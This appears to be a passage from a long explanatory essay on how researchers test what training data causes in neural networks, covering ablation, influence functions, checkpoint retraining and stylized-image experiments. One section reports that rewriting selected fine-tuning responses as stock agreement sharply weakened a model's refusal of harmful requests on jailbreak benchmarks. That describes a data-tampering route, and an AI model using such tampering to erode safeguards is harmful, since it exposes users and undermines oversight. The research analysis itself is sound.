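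Misra and Mahowald tested whether the networks could do as well on any word order by replacing all the AANNs with scrambled ones and writing a matching test for each scrambled order. Networks trained on the order "five beautiful a days" got 37% on the test for that order and about 43% on the test for normal AANNs, which were absent from their training text. Something else in the corpus must therefore favour the normal order.

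The networks had also learned something about meaning. People reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil, not the five together. Networks trained without AANNs also gave such adjectives low scores, much as networks trained with AANNs did.

### Removing related constructions as well

Misra and Mahowald had four ideas about what the networks might be learning from, and removed the relevant text for each:

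- Phrases like "the beautiful five days", with some other determiner in place of "a" (15,781 instances). A network might learn that "a" can often replace "the".
- Phrases like "a few days" and "a couple bottles", which put "a" before a plural noun (55,373 instances).
- The same phrases together with measurements treated as singular, as in "five miles is a long way to go" (62,744 instances).
- The tendency for "a" to come before adjectives. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, so they removed 571,874 instances to make the two equally common.

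As a control, they removed randomly chosen text from outside the four categories, matching the largest of these deletions in size.

When the AANNs were also absent, three of the four deletions substantially lowered the networks' scores on the test sentences. The fourth, removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", made almost no difference. Removing singular measurements and phrases like "a few days" made unseen AANNs 36.5% less likely on average. Random deletion did less harm, so a general loss of text does not explain these results. The simple model that uses only the three preceding words was mostly unaffected, except by the deletion that made adjectives and numerals equally common after "a", so the effect of that deletion may come largely from local word statistics.

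With the AANNs left in the training text, the same deletions made much less difference. Removing the singular measurements still lowered the scores somewhat, but after the other deletions the networks scored close to those trained on the full corpus.

This pattern suggests that the AANNs and the related constructions are partly redundant. Let $S$ be a network's average score, with $D$ standing for the direct examples and $R$ for the related constructions in its training text. If each contributed a fixed amount, removing $R$ would cost the same with or without $D$. The results instead have the form

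$$S(D \text{ and } R) - S(D \text{ only}) \;<\; S(R \text{ only}) - S(\text{neither}).$$

When the training text contains AANNs, a network can learn from them much of what it would otherwise have to learn from related constructions such as "a few days". An experimenter who deleted only the related constructions would therefore have concluded that they hardly mattered. This is overdetermination only in a loose sense, because removing the AANNs alone still lowered accuracy by 23 points.

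Misra and Mahowald report these results as average scores, not accuracies, so it is unclear whether networks without either kind of evidence would still have got many items right, perhaps by using another source of evidence that nobody thought to remove.

### What influence functions estimate

Deleting "a few days" tests a linguist's specific guess about indirect evidence, but nobody has such a guess for most constructions. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to look for indirect evidence without one. They ranked every sentence in a Wikipedia corpus by influence for each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, excluded those that Patil and colleagues' filters marked as direct examples, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest for each phenomenon.

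An influence function estimates a *leave-one-out effect*, the change in a network's score if one training example were missing. Measuring this directly for Dai and colleagues' corpus would take about 2.4 million training runs. The influence function instead starts from one trained network and calculates how the score would change if an example counted slightly less.

Suppose training on $n$ examples has reached the weights $\theta$ at which the average loss is lowest. There the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. If example $z$ counts a little less, the pulls no longer cancel, and the weights settle somewhere else. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves upward around $\theta$, since a sharp curve keeps them in place. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss describes this curvature. Extending the small change until $z$ no longer counts at all gives

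$$\phi(\theta_{-z}) - \phi(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z(\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without $z$, $\phi$ is the score of interest, $\ell_z$ is the loss on $z$, and $\nabla$ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase.

We can check the approximation on a model with a single weight. Suppose training sets the weight to the number with the smallest average squared distance from 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is their mean, 3. Without the 6, the weight would be 2, a change of −1. If the loss is half the squared distance, its curvature is 1 and its slope on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts a change of −3/4. The prediction has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it gets closer with more examples.

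The score has to change smoothly with the weights, so accuracy is unsuitable. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the slope of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. Dai and colleagues instead calculated influence on the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the *margin* $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. This loss is small when the network gives the grammatical sentence a much higher probability, and it is most sensitive to the pairs that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong.

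### Why retraining is the check

The formula is reliable only if training has reached a minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, a condition neural networks do not meet. Researchers also have to approximate the curvature matrix, because for a network with 67 million weights it has more than four thousand trillion entries. Dai and colleagues therefore read a high influence score as a sign that the network's preferences would respond to giving the sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would do.

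Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well influence scores pick out relevant sentences. They identified grammatical pairs that a network got right only when the direct examples were in its training text, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each pair contained the construction. In the network trained on the most text, up to 86% did for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". The share for reflexives was considerably higher in networks trained on less text. Many of the sentences without the construction were still related to it, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Influence scores are a reasonable way to find candidate sentences, but testing their effect still requires removing them and retraining the network.

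Dai and colleagues did this with five networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each phenomenon, they retrained every network from its original starting weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. They chose the 60,000 sentences using one set of BLiMP pairs and measured accuracy on another, so the sentences could not look important merely because they suited the pairs used to select them.

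Removing the influential sentences cost more accuracy than removing similar random ones in all 75 combinations of phenomenon and network. The extra loss, with its median of about 12 percentage points, varied widely between phenomena, as these six show:

| Phenomenon and example | Direct examples, share of corpus | Accuracy without random sentences | Accuracy without influential sentences | Extra loss in points |
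|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb: "The dress crumples" | 11.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| Quantifiers after "there": "There aren't many lights darkening" | 1.2% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 4.4 |
| Verb after a second noun: "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 18.3% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 9.7 |
| Comparative quantifiers: "more than 5 forks" | 7.2% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 32.4 |
| "Ever" after "only": "Only Bill would ever complain" | 0.09% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
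| Reflexive moved forward: "It's herself who Karen criticized" | under 0.01% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |

The direct examples stayed in the corpus throughout. The two largest losses were for phenomena with very few direct examples, as one would expect if direct and indirect evidence can substitute for each other. Comparative quantifiers don't fit this pattern, since they had plenty of direct examples and the loss was still 32 points. Dai and colleagues found a clearer relation with the original networks' accuracy, with larger losses on phenomena where that accuracy was lower.

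The damage was also specific to the targeted phenomenon, rather than a general decline in grammar. Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing the sentences chosen for another phenomenon.

It is less clear that the deleted sentences had taught the networks a rule. A network that knows nothing about reflexives should get roughly half the pairs right, but the retrained networks got only 6% right on the sentences about Karen, so they had come to strongly prefer the ungrammatical version. The selection and evaluation pairs are built from the same BLiMP templates. Some of the deleted sentences may therefore have raised accuracy by making one template more familiar, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge for phenomena that the networks had barely learned.

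Some of the "indirect" sentences were direct. One sentence on the list for "this sketch" and "these sketches" ends with "compete with those products", a direct example of the same rule. The filter missed this sentence because it only targeted nouns that occur in BLiMP, and "products" does not. Patil and colleagues designed the filter this way to test whether networks extend a rule to new nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the selected sentences by hand, so the number of other direct examples is uncertain.

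### What "not necessary" means here

Whether AANNs are necessary depends on how well the network has to perform. In Misra and Mahowald's set-up, a network can get 47% of the test right without them, which is better than chance, but on average it needs them to get 70%, the score of a network trained on the full corpus. The rest of this corpus was therefore enough to teach this kind of network a good part of the construction, assuming that the program used to remove AANNs missed few of them.

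The result may differ with more training text. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered four grammatical phenomena out of corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They report that with at least 1.3 billion tokens, filtering reduced accuracy to chance or below for every phenomenon except quantifiers after "there", where they suspect the filter missed some examples. They also cite an experiment by Oba and colleagues (2024) in which networks learned about made-up words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. They ask whether earlier networks had generalized or had stayed slightly above chance because of word combinations the filters missed.

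That is a fair challenge to the BLiMP results, where guessing already gives 50%. It is less of a problem for AANNs, because the models limited to short word sequences got none of them right. Sindlinger and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they trained with a single seed. For questions such as "Which girls ran?", their network with 1.3 billion tokens was below chance even before filtering, so only the largest network gives much evidence about that phenomenon. Its accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5% after filtering. For words like "anymore", its accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. But the correct sentence in their example, "I'm not playing anymore", is one word longer than the incorrect one, and longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. A network that had learned nothing might therefore score below 50%, and 54% could still reflect some learning from other sentences.

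Removing one sentence at a time can also make a whole group of sentences look unimportant. Suppose a network needs any 100 of 1,000 interchangeable sentences to learn a rule. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Removing 900 also changes nothing, but removing 901 prevents the network from learning the rule. The thousand leave-one-out effects add up to zero, although the network learned the rule only because of these sentences. An influence function would probably miss them too, because it estimates the effect of each sentence with the others still present. Dai and colleagues' 12 points therefore measure the contribution of the particular sentences they removed, and the corpus may contain much more indirect evidence that can't be detected from any single sentence's score.

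For phenomena with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 of those at random. Accuracy on sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" was then 90.0%, compared with 90.1% after removing unrelated sentences. Direct examples may still help with this construction even though accuracy barely differed, because the corpus had about 447,000 of them and the retrained networks still had 87% to learn from.

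## Deleting, reweighting or rewriting the same training examples

To find out what a training example contributes, researchers can delete it, replace it with an unrelated example, or rewrite it so that a network learns something else from it. They then compare networks trained with and without the original example. The three methods can give different results because the networks trained without the original example see different data in its place.

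### Because of this rather than what?

Suppose Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) takes this example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, who thought the question "Did her moderate smoking cause it?" has no definite answer as it stands. Moderate smoking causes cancer relative to not smoking, and prevents it relative to heavy smoking.

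This is a *contrastive* view of causation. In Jonathan Schaffer's version, a causal claim has four parts: *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**, where *c\** and *e\** are alternatives to the cause and the effect. His test is roughly whether *e\** would have happened if *c\** had. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) applies the idea to guinea pigs, which are black if they have at least one copy of the gene variant B and white if they have two copies of b. A guinea pig with two copies of B is black because it has BB rather than bb, but not because it has BB rather than Bb, since Bb would have made it black too.

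Suppose some networks learn to close brackets from computer code, and would also have learned this from mathematical writing but not from children's stories. Then they close brackets because they were trained on code rather than stories, but not because they were trained on code rather than mathematics.

Defenders of ordinary two-part causation reply that we can simply ask whether the cancer would have occurred if Jane had not smoked moderately, but answering this requires deciding what she would have done instead. *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) discusses this difficulty for David Lewis's account. The nearest alternative to Socrates drinking the hemlock is that he drinks slightly less. He would still have died, so the hemlock would not count as a cause of his death. Lewis answered that we should imagine the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history". Other philosophers then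 asked what excision leaves behind, because a void where Socrates had been drinking would have large effects of its own.

If experimenters delete documents from a training text, either training ends sooner or other documents fill the space. Every arm without the factor has something in its place, and a careful causal claim includes that alternative. According to *Causation and contrast classes*, causation is well defined without a named alternative only if all the alternatives under consideration would have changed the effect in the relevant way, or none would. If a property disappears whether researchers delete, replace or rewrite the examples, they can say that it exists because of those examples. If the results differ, they have to add "rather than" and name the replacement.

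### Restarting from a checkpoint

The procedure that Nadkarni and colleagues propose in *Rewriting History* makes the replacement an explicit choice. It also avoids training a whole network again, by starting from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. This requires the original text in its original order, and the running averages that the learning rule carries over from earlier steps. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The recipe has three stages:

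1. Choose a checkpoint and a set of test items on which the model shows the behaviour there. For factual knowledge, these were items that the model first got right at that checkpoint and continued to get right at later ones, which makes lucky guesses less likely.
2. Search the text between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that might be responsible.
3. Change those documents, return to the previous checkpoint, and train over the edited text.

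If $\theta$ stands for the weights at the previous checkpoint, $D$ for the original stretch of text and $D'$ for the edited one, the effect is

$$\phi(A(\theta, D')) - \phi(A(\theta, D)),$$

where $A$ now means training onwards from $\theta$, and $\phi$ is the score as before.

The second term needs its own runs. Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the same stretch of training from the same weights, on the same text in the same order, gave different results, which they attributed to splitting the work across many processors. In one of their studies, they chose the targeted questions so that the models should have got every one right, but when they repeated the unedited stretch, the models got only 78% to 90% right. Comparing the edited runs with the original run would have counted this loss as an effect of the edit. This variation also limits how well pairing runs by seed works in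 practice, because even identical inputs did not guarantee the same outcome here.

### Facts, pronouns and exam questions

The first case study was about facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". Nadkarni and colleagues took the documents that mentioned both halves of a targeted fact, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the stretch of training data, and replaced them with unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length. Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. They then replaced every document that mentioned either half. This suppressed the learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the edits had not made the models worse in general.

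The wider edit is harder to interpret. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents naming only one half of a fact contribute to learning it. But the test ranks candidate answers by their probability, and a model that has not been trained on the word "Athens" for several hundred steps may give it a low probability after any question. Testing the model on other questions with the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

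They also ran the reverse experiment, moving documents that mention both halves of a fact from the next stretch into the current one. The models then got more of these facts right earlier, though not all of them.

The second case study rewrote documents instead of replacing them. The model's task was to identify whom the pronoun refers to in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Nadkarni and colleagues targeted sentences that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other. In documents mentioning the professions concerned, they changed every stereotyped pronoun to the opposite gender. This reduced the accuracy gap in both models, for both male and female stereotypes, and more so in the smaller model. The samples were small, with only 18 and 29 sentence pairs for the larger model.

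The third used multiple-choice questions from three standard tests. Many of these questions have no pair of names to search for, so a search engine selected 1,000 documents per question by shared keywords or similar meaning. Unrelated documents replaced them.

| Test and model size | Accuracy, unedited text | Without keyword matches | Without meaning matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
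| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the baseline of 25% to 28%. The OpenBookQA figures come from about 50 questions per model, so a fall of 12.7 points means about six fewer correct answers.

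### What a partial fall shows

None of the narrower edits removed the behaviour completely. Nadkarni and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because they count a property of the data as a cause if changing it measurably changes the behaviour. They write, "We do not expect or claim that our interventions target the sole causal factor", and add that their results show other factors also contribute.

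The model may have kept some accuracy because it had learned from documents before the checkpoint, or because it pieced a fact together from documents that each contain only part of it. The search may also have missed relevant documents. GPT-5 judged a sample of the matches and found enough information to answer the question in only 10% to 61% of them, depending on the test and the search method. A partial fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the relevant documents have a weak effect, or that they have a strong effect but the search found too few of them.

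The size of the fall is not a reliable measure of a factor's share of the credit, because such shares need not add up to 100%. If a model needs both of two documents to learn a fact, removing either one removes all of the accuracy, so each would get 100% of the credit. If either document would have been enough, which is called overdetermination, removing just one causes no fall, so neither would get any credit.

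For the smaller model on SciQ, accuracy was 89.8% with the keyword matches and 48.3% without them. By the bounds given earlier, the probability of necessity is between 46% and 58%, meaning that this share of the correct answers would have been wrong if unrelated documents had replaced the matches. This result applies only to this stretch of training and this replacement, and it doesn't show whether the replacement made the model miss the same questions in every run or different ones.

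### Early and late edits

Nadkarni and colleagues edited text from early in training, just before the models first got the targeted facts and exam questions right. Those edits test *acquisition*, but only its last stage, because the model may have read about Athens many times before that point, and the edited documents may only have supplied the little it still needed to answer correctly.

The comparison also stops at the next checkpoint, so it cannot show whether the intervention prevented the model from learning the fact or only delayed it. The experiment supports the claim that the documents caused the model to know the fact by step 2,000 rather than later, but not the claim that the model would never have learned it without them.

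An edit late in training can show whether the model needs further evidence to keep a property, which is *maintenance*, or whether more evidence strengthens it. It can't show what first produced the property, because the checkpoint from which both arms start already has it. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Biderman and colleagues (2023), who swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in training to see how this affected gender bias. If bias falls after a late swap, then later text can weaken it, but this doesn't show that earlier pronouns produced it.

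If editing the data late in training has no effect on a property, that also doesn't show where the property came from. A model that learned the capital of Greece from documents in its first few thousand steps might retain it to the end of training even if every later document about Athens were deleted.

Testing whether networks need a factor to acquire a property or to maintain it requires four groups of networks, trained with the factor present throughout, only early, only late, or never. If the property survives in networks that had the factor only early, they did not need the factor to maintain it. If the property appears in networks that had the factor only late, early exposure was not essential. Only the networks that never had the factor show whether the property needed it at all.

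### Four changes to the same 1,600 examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied what they did to a fixed set of training examples. They studied *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training in which a model already trained on a large amount of text learns from instructions paired with good responses. The behaviour they examined was *abstention*, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world.

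They used influence functions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on abstention. They took the top 1,600, which should encourage it, and the bottom 1,600, which should discourage it, and did four things to each group:

- deleted the examples
- doubled their weight in the loss
- kept the instructions but replaced the responses with stock refusals (*aligned* rewriting)
- kept the instructions but replaced the responses with stock agreement, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" (*opposed* rewriting)

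They retrained four models from the same starting weights with the data in the same order, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples as a control.

Deletion and doubling had small, unstable effects on abstention, some in the wrong direction. Other weights, and sets of 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce a consistent pattern either. Opposed rewriting reduced abstention, and aligned rewriting increased it in all four models. The figures below give the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after aligned rewriting.

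| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top 1,600 rewritten | Bottom 1,600 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered, but the gains were largest for the kinds of unanswerable question used in the ranking, so the improvement was not just a general increase in refusals.

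Rewriting the bottom 1,600 examples had the larger effect in three of the four models, likely because it changed the responses more. One of the top examples asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response was already a refusal, so replacing it with another refusal changed little. Aligned rewriting added little when Luo and colleagues chose examples whose internal representation in the model looked most like that of an unanswerable question. They similarly suggest that this was probably because many of the responses were already abstentions.

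For the refusal of harmful requests, they report the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2's scores on two safety tests for all four changes, where higher scores are safer. With the original data, the model scored 79.2 on WildJailbreak and 84.1 on HarmBench.

| Change | WildJailbreak: top | Bottom | Random | HarmBench: top | Bottom | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
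| Double weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Aligned rewriting | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Opposed rewriting | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Deleting random examples lowered both scores more than deleting the selected ones, so the small effects of deletion are no evidence that the selected examples mattered. Opposed rewriting had a very large effect. On WildJailbreak, rewriting the top examples and rewriting random ones lowered the score by almost the same amount, so most of the fall came from the new responses. On HarmBench, rewriting the top examples lowered the score about twice as much as rewriting random ones, so the selection mattered there.

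### Does rewriting bring in a new cause?

One objection is that rewriting examples does not remove a cause. If a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on 1,600 responses rewritten as stock phrases of agreement, those phrases are the obvious explanation, and the original responses may have had nothing to do with its earlier refusals.

A little algebra supports the objection. Let $g$ be the combined pull of the 1,600 original examples on the weights at some step, and $g'$ the pull of the rewritten ones. Deletion changes the total pull by $-g$, doubling changes it by $+g$, and rewriting changes it by

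$$-g + g'.$$

Rewriting therefore amounts to deleting the original examples and adding new ones. Deleting the top 1,600 examples lowered the WildJailbreak score by 0.8 points, while opposed rewriting lowered it by 45.8. The effects of deleting and adding need not sum exactly, because the weights soon differ between training runs, but nearly all of the fall seems to come from the new examples' contribution, $g'$.

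Luo and colleagues accept much of this. They warn against treating rewriting as a stronger form of reweighting, and use influence scores only to decide which examples to rewrite. They claim that these examples are good places to intervene. The random control supports this claim for abstention, where rewriting random examples raised the abstention rate by at most 5.5 points and rewriting the selected ones raised it by 7.4 to 20.8 points.

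A second reply, based on the contrastive view, is that the model did refuse harmful requests because the selected examples had their original responses rather than stock agreements. This is a causal claim, and it is useful to someone worried about tampering with training data, but it does not explain where the refusals came from. The deletion results suggest that the model did not need these 1,600 examples to refuse, perhaps because the remaining 62,400 included other safety examples.

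Rewriting also has the advantage that it can leave more of the text unchanged than deletion does. The documents in which Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns made up 4.5% to 12.1% of the stretch, but the swaps changed less than 1% of its words. Deleting the documents would also have removed all their other information about the professions. A rewrite loses this advantage if it changes length and tone along with the behaviour, because it is then a bundled intervention, which alters several possible causes at once.

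In the pronoun experiment, changing every "he" near a male-dominated profession to "she" removed the stereotyped association and taught the opposite one, so either change could explain the fall in bias. The researchers could also have met the objection more directly by choosing each document's pronouns at random, so that the text favoured neither gender. A similar fall in bias would then show that the stereotyped association had contributed to the bias, while a much smaller fall would suggest that most of the original effect came from teaching the opposite association.

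## Training on stylized images: when one change alters several things

Like the pronoun swaps, a well-known experiment in image recognition changed more than one thing. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) retrained a network on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The retrained network relied more on the shapes of objects and coped better with noisy and distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that relying on shape had made it more robust. But repainting changes a lot about a photograph, and some other change could have produced the robustness.

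### Cats with elephant skin

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out what networks trained on it go by, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used *style transfer*, a technique that gives one image the colours and surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 of these *cue-conflict* images. Their measure, the *shape bias*, ignores answers that match neither cue:

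$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. People had a shape bias of 96%. ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, had one of 22%.

They then repainted each photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its fur takes on the brushwork of the painting, so texture no longer helps to identify it. They checked this with networks that can use only small patches of an image. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of images when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but for only 10% when trained and tested on repainted ones. After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50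 had a shape bias of 81%.

This network also did better than the ordinary one on nearly every distortion they tried, apart from blur, although it had not trained on any of them. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. This explanation is plausible, but it fits less well with their results on ImageNet-C, a standard test with 15 kinds of image corruption.

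| Training images | Mean corruption error | Error with Gaussian noise | Error with defocus blur | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.1% |
| Repainted only | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 60.2% |
| Both together | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 76.7% |

The network with an 81% shape bias was trained only on repainted images, and it did slightly worse on this test than the ordinary network, possibly because it was less accurate on undistorted photographs. The large improvement came from training on repainted and ordinary images together. The retrained networks also started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet, so they had more training in total.

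### What an intervention must leave alone

In the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, *X* causes *Y* if an intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Much then depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for *I* to be an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y*:

- *I* alone determines the value of *X*, overriding its usual causes.
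- *I* does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
- Nothing that causes *I* affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
- *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* unchanged, apart from any on the route from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

To test whether something causes an outcome, an experiment must not affect that outcome by any other route. Drug trials use placebos for this reason. Taking a pill can make patients feel better merely because they expect it to work, so comparing the pill with no pill does not isolate the drug's effect.

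Suppose *I* is the decision to repaint the training images, *X* is the network's reliance on shape, and *Y* is its robustness. Geirhos and colleagues had no good reason to assume that *I* affects *Y* only through *X*. Repainting also shows the network objects in an enormous variety of colours, contrasts and surface patterns. Engineers often vary training images to make networks more robust, a practice called *data augmentation*, and the variety here might improve robustness even if the network's reliance on shape doesn't change. If so, repainting also violates the condition about other causes of *Y*, since the variety of the training images is one of them.

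Repainting is therefore a bundled intervention on shape reliance. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed", a term that *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* attributes to Woodward. Repainting can still be a good intervention on *X* if *X* is whether the training images are repainted, because every effect of repainting is then an effect of *X*. Geirhos and colleagues could therefore conclude that repainting increased shape bias and that repainting, at least alongside ordinary photographs, improved robustness, but not that the increase in shape bias improved robustness.

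In Geirhos and colleagues' explanation, repainting increases shape reliance, which in turn increases robustness. Shape reliance is therefore a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has its effect. In the alternative explanation, repainting increases both shape reliance and variety, but only the variety increases robustness. Both explanations predict that repainting will increase shape reliance and robustness together.

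Both routes could also be real. If their effects simply add up, the change in robustness is

$$\Delta R = \beta\,\Delta S + \gamma\,\Delta V,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in shape reliance, $\Delta V$ is the change in variety, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of their effects. A single contrast gives one equation with two unknowns. To separate them, researchers need other changes to the training images that alter shape reliance and variety in different proportions.

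### Splitting repainting into parts

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues made such changes. They used about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and a smaller network, ResNet18. Besides ordinary and repainted photographs, their arms included:

- *edge maps*, black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from the photographs, which keep the outlines and remove the texture
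- *stylized edges*, which are edge maps repainted in the style of paintings
- photographs repainted in the style of other photographs from the same collection
- *superpositions*, which blend each photograph half and half with its stylized edges.

Each network except the ordinary one trained first on its own type of image, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All of them classified about 87% of undistorted photographs correctly, so differences in robustness do not simply reflect overall performance.

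On 400 cue-conflict images, the ordinary network made 63 shape-based choices, the one trained on repainted photographs made 144, and the one trained on edge maps made 155. Edge maps increased shape reliance at least as much as repainting did. Mummadi and colleagues then added style randomization, which randomly alters the strength of the network's internal signals while it trains on ordinary photographs. With this addition, the edge-map network made 193 shape-based choices.

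The next table gives accuracy on corrupted images. The choices are for the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to classes the networks had learned.

| Training images | Shape choices | Texture choices | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
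| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Superpositions | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The figures for edge maps appear to come from the network with style randomization, because the counts match that version. That network made four times as many shape choices as the ordinary network and was slightly less robust. The superposition network made far fewer shape choices and was the most robust. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape choices and robustness is about −0.04.

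Four of the rows cover photographs and edges, each with and without repainting. Repainting increased accuracy on corrupted images by 13.0 points for photographs and 9.8 points for edges. Using edges instead of photographs reduced that accuracy by 2.7 points without repainting and 5.8 points with repainting, although shape choices increased in both cases. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using the styles of paintings.

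Mummadi and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with other networks. Each cell shows shape choices out of 400, followed by accuracy on corrupted images.

| Network | Ordinary | Edge maps | Superpositions | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, different normalization | 58; 57.8% | 128; 50.8% | 91; 72.0% | 151; 72.9% |
| ResNet50 | 65; 58.0% | 164; 52.2% | 102; 78.1% | 141; 78.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 55; 62.7% | 167; 60.2% | 118; 79.0% | 154; 80.3% |
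| MobileNetV2 | 90; 56.5% | 160; 56.0% | 138; 70.0% | 189; 72.2% |

Edge maps did not reliably produce more shape choices than repainting, and in two of these networks they produced fewer. The argument does not depend on that comparison, because in all four networks edge maps produced many more shape choices than ordinary training but no gain in robustness. Superpositions produced fewer shape choices than repainting, yet came within about two points of its robustness. The tables give one figure per network and no spread across seeds, so the agreement across networks is the best evidence that these differences are not noise.

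### Edge maps are a bundle too

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting works as a strong form of data augmentation and that increased shape bias is only a byproduct. The evidence for the role of augmentation is good, but calling shape bias a byproduct implies that $\beta$ is zero, and training on edge maps cannot establish that by itself. Edge maps lack colour, shading and the other regularities of natural images, so training on them may have harmed robustness and hidden a benefit from shape bias.

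The researchers also trained the networks differently. In the second stage, they gave errors on edge maps a hundredth of the weight of errors on photographs, because a larger weight lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Errors on repainted photographs kept their full weight. The ordinary network trained for 100 passes over its data, and the others for 150.

A fairer comparison is between the network that trained first on edge maps and the one that trained first on repainted photographs, since both then trained on repainted and ordinary photographs. Starting with edge maps nearly doubled the shape choices, from 34 to 62, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 6 points. Even in this comparison, the edge-map network had trained on repainted photographs for only half as long, which could explain its lower accuracy.

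In these set-ups, a large increase in shape choices is not sufficient for robustness, and most of the gain can occur with a smaller increase than repainting produces. Shape reliance might still contribute a little, or contribute only when the training images are also varied. A *matched control* would test this more directly by keeping repainting's side effects while letting the network continue to rely on texture. For example, researchers could repaint each class with its own set of paintings, so that brushwork varies widely across the whole collection but still identifies the class. If robustness improved as much as with random paintings, the increase in shape reliance could not be the reason. The control would be imperfect because each class would appear in fewer styles.

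### Treatments with several versions

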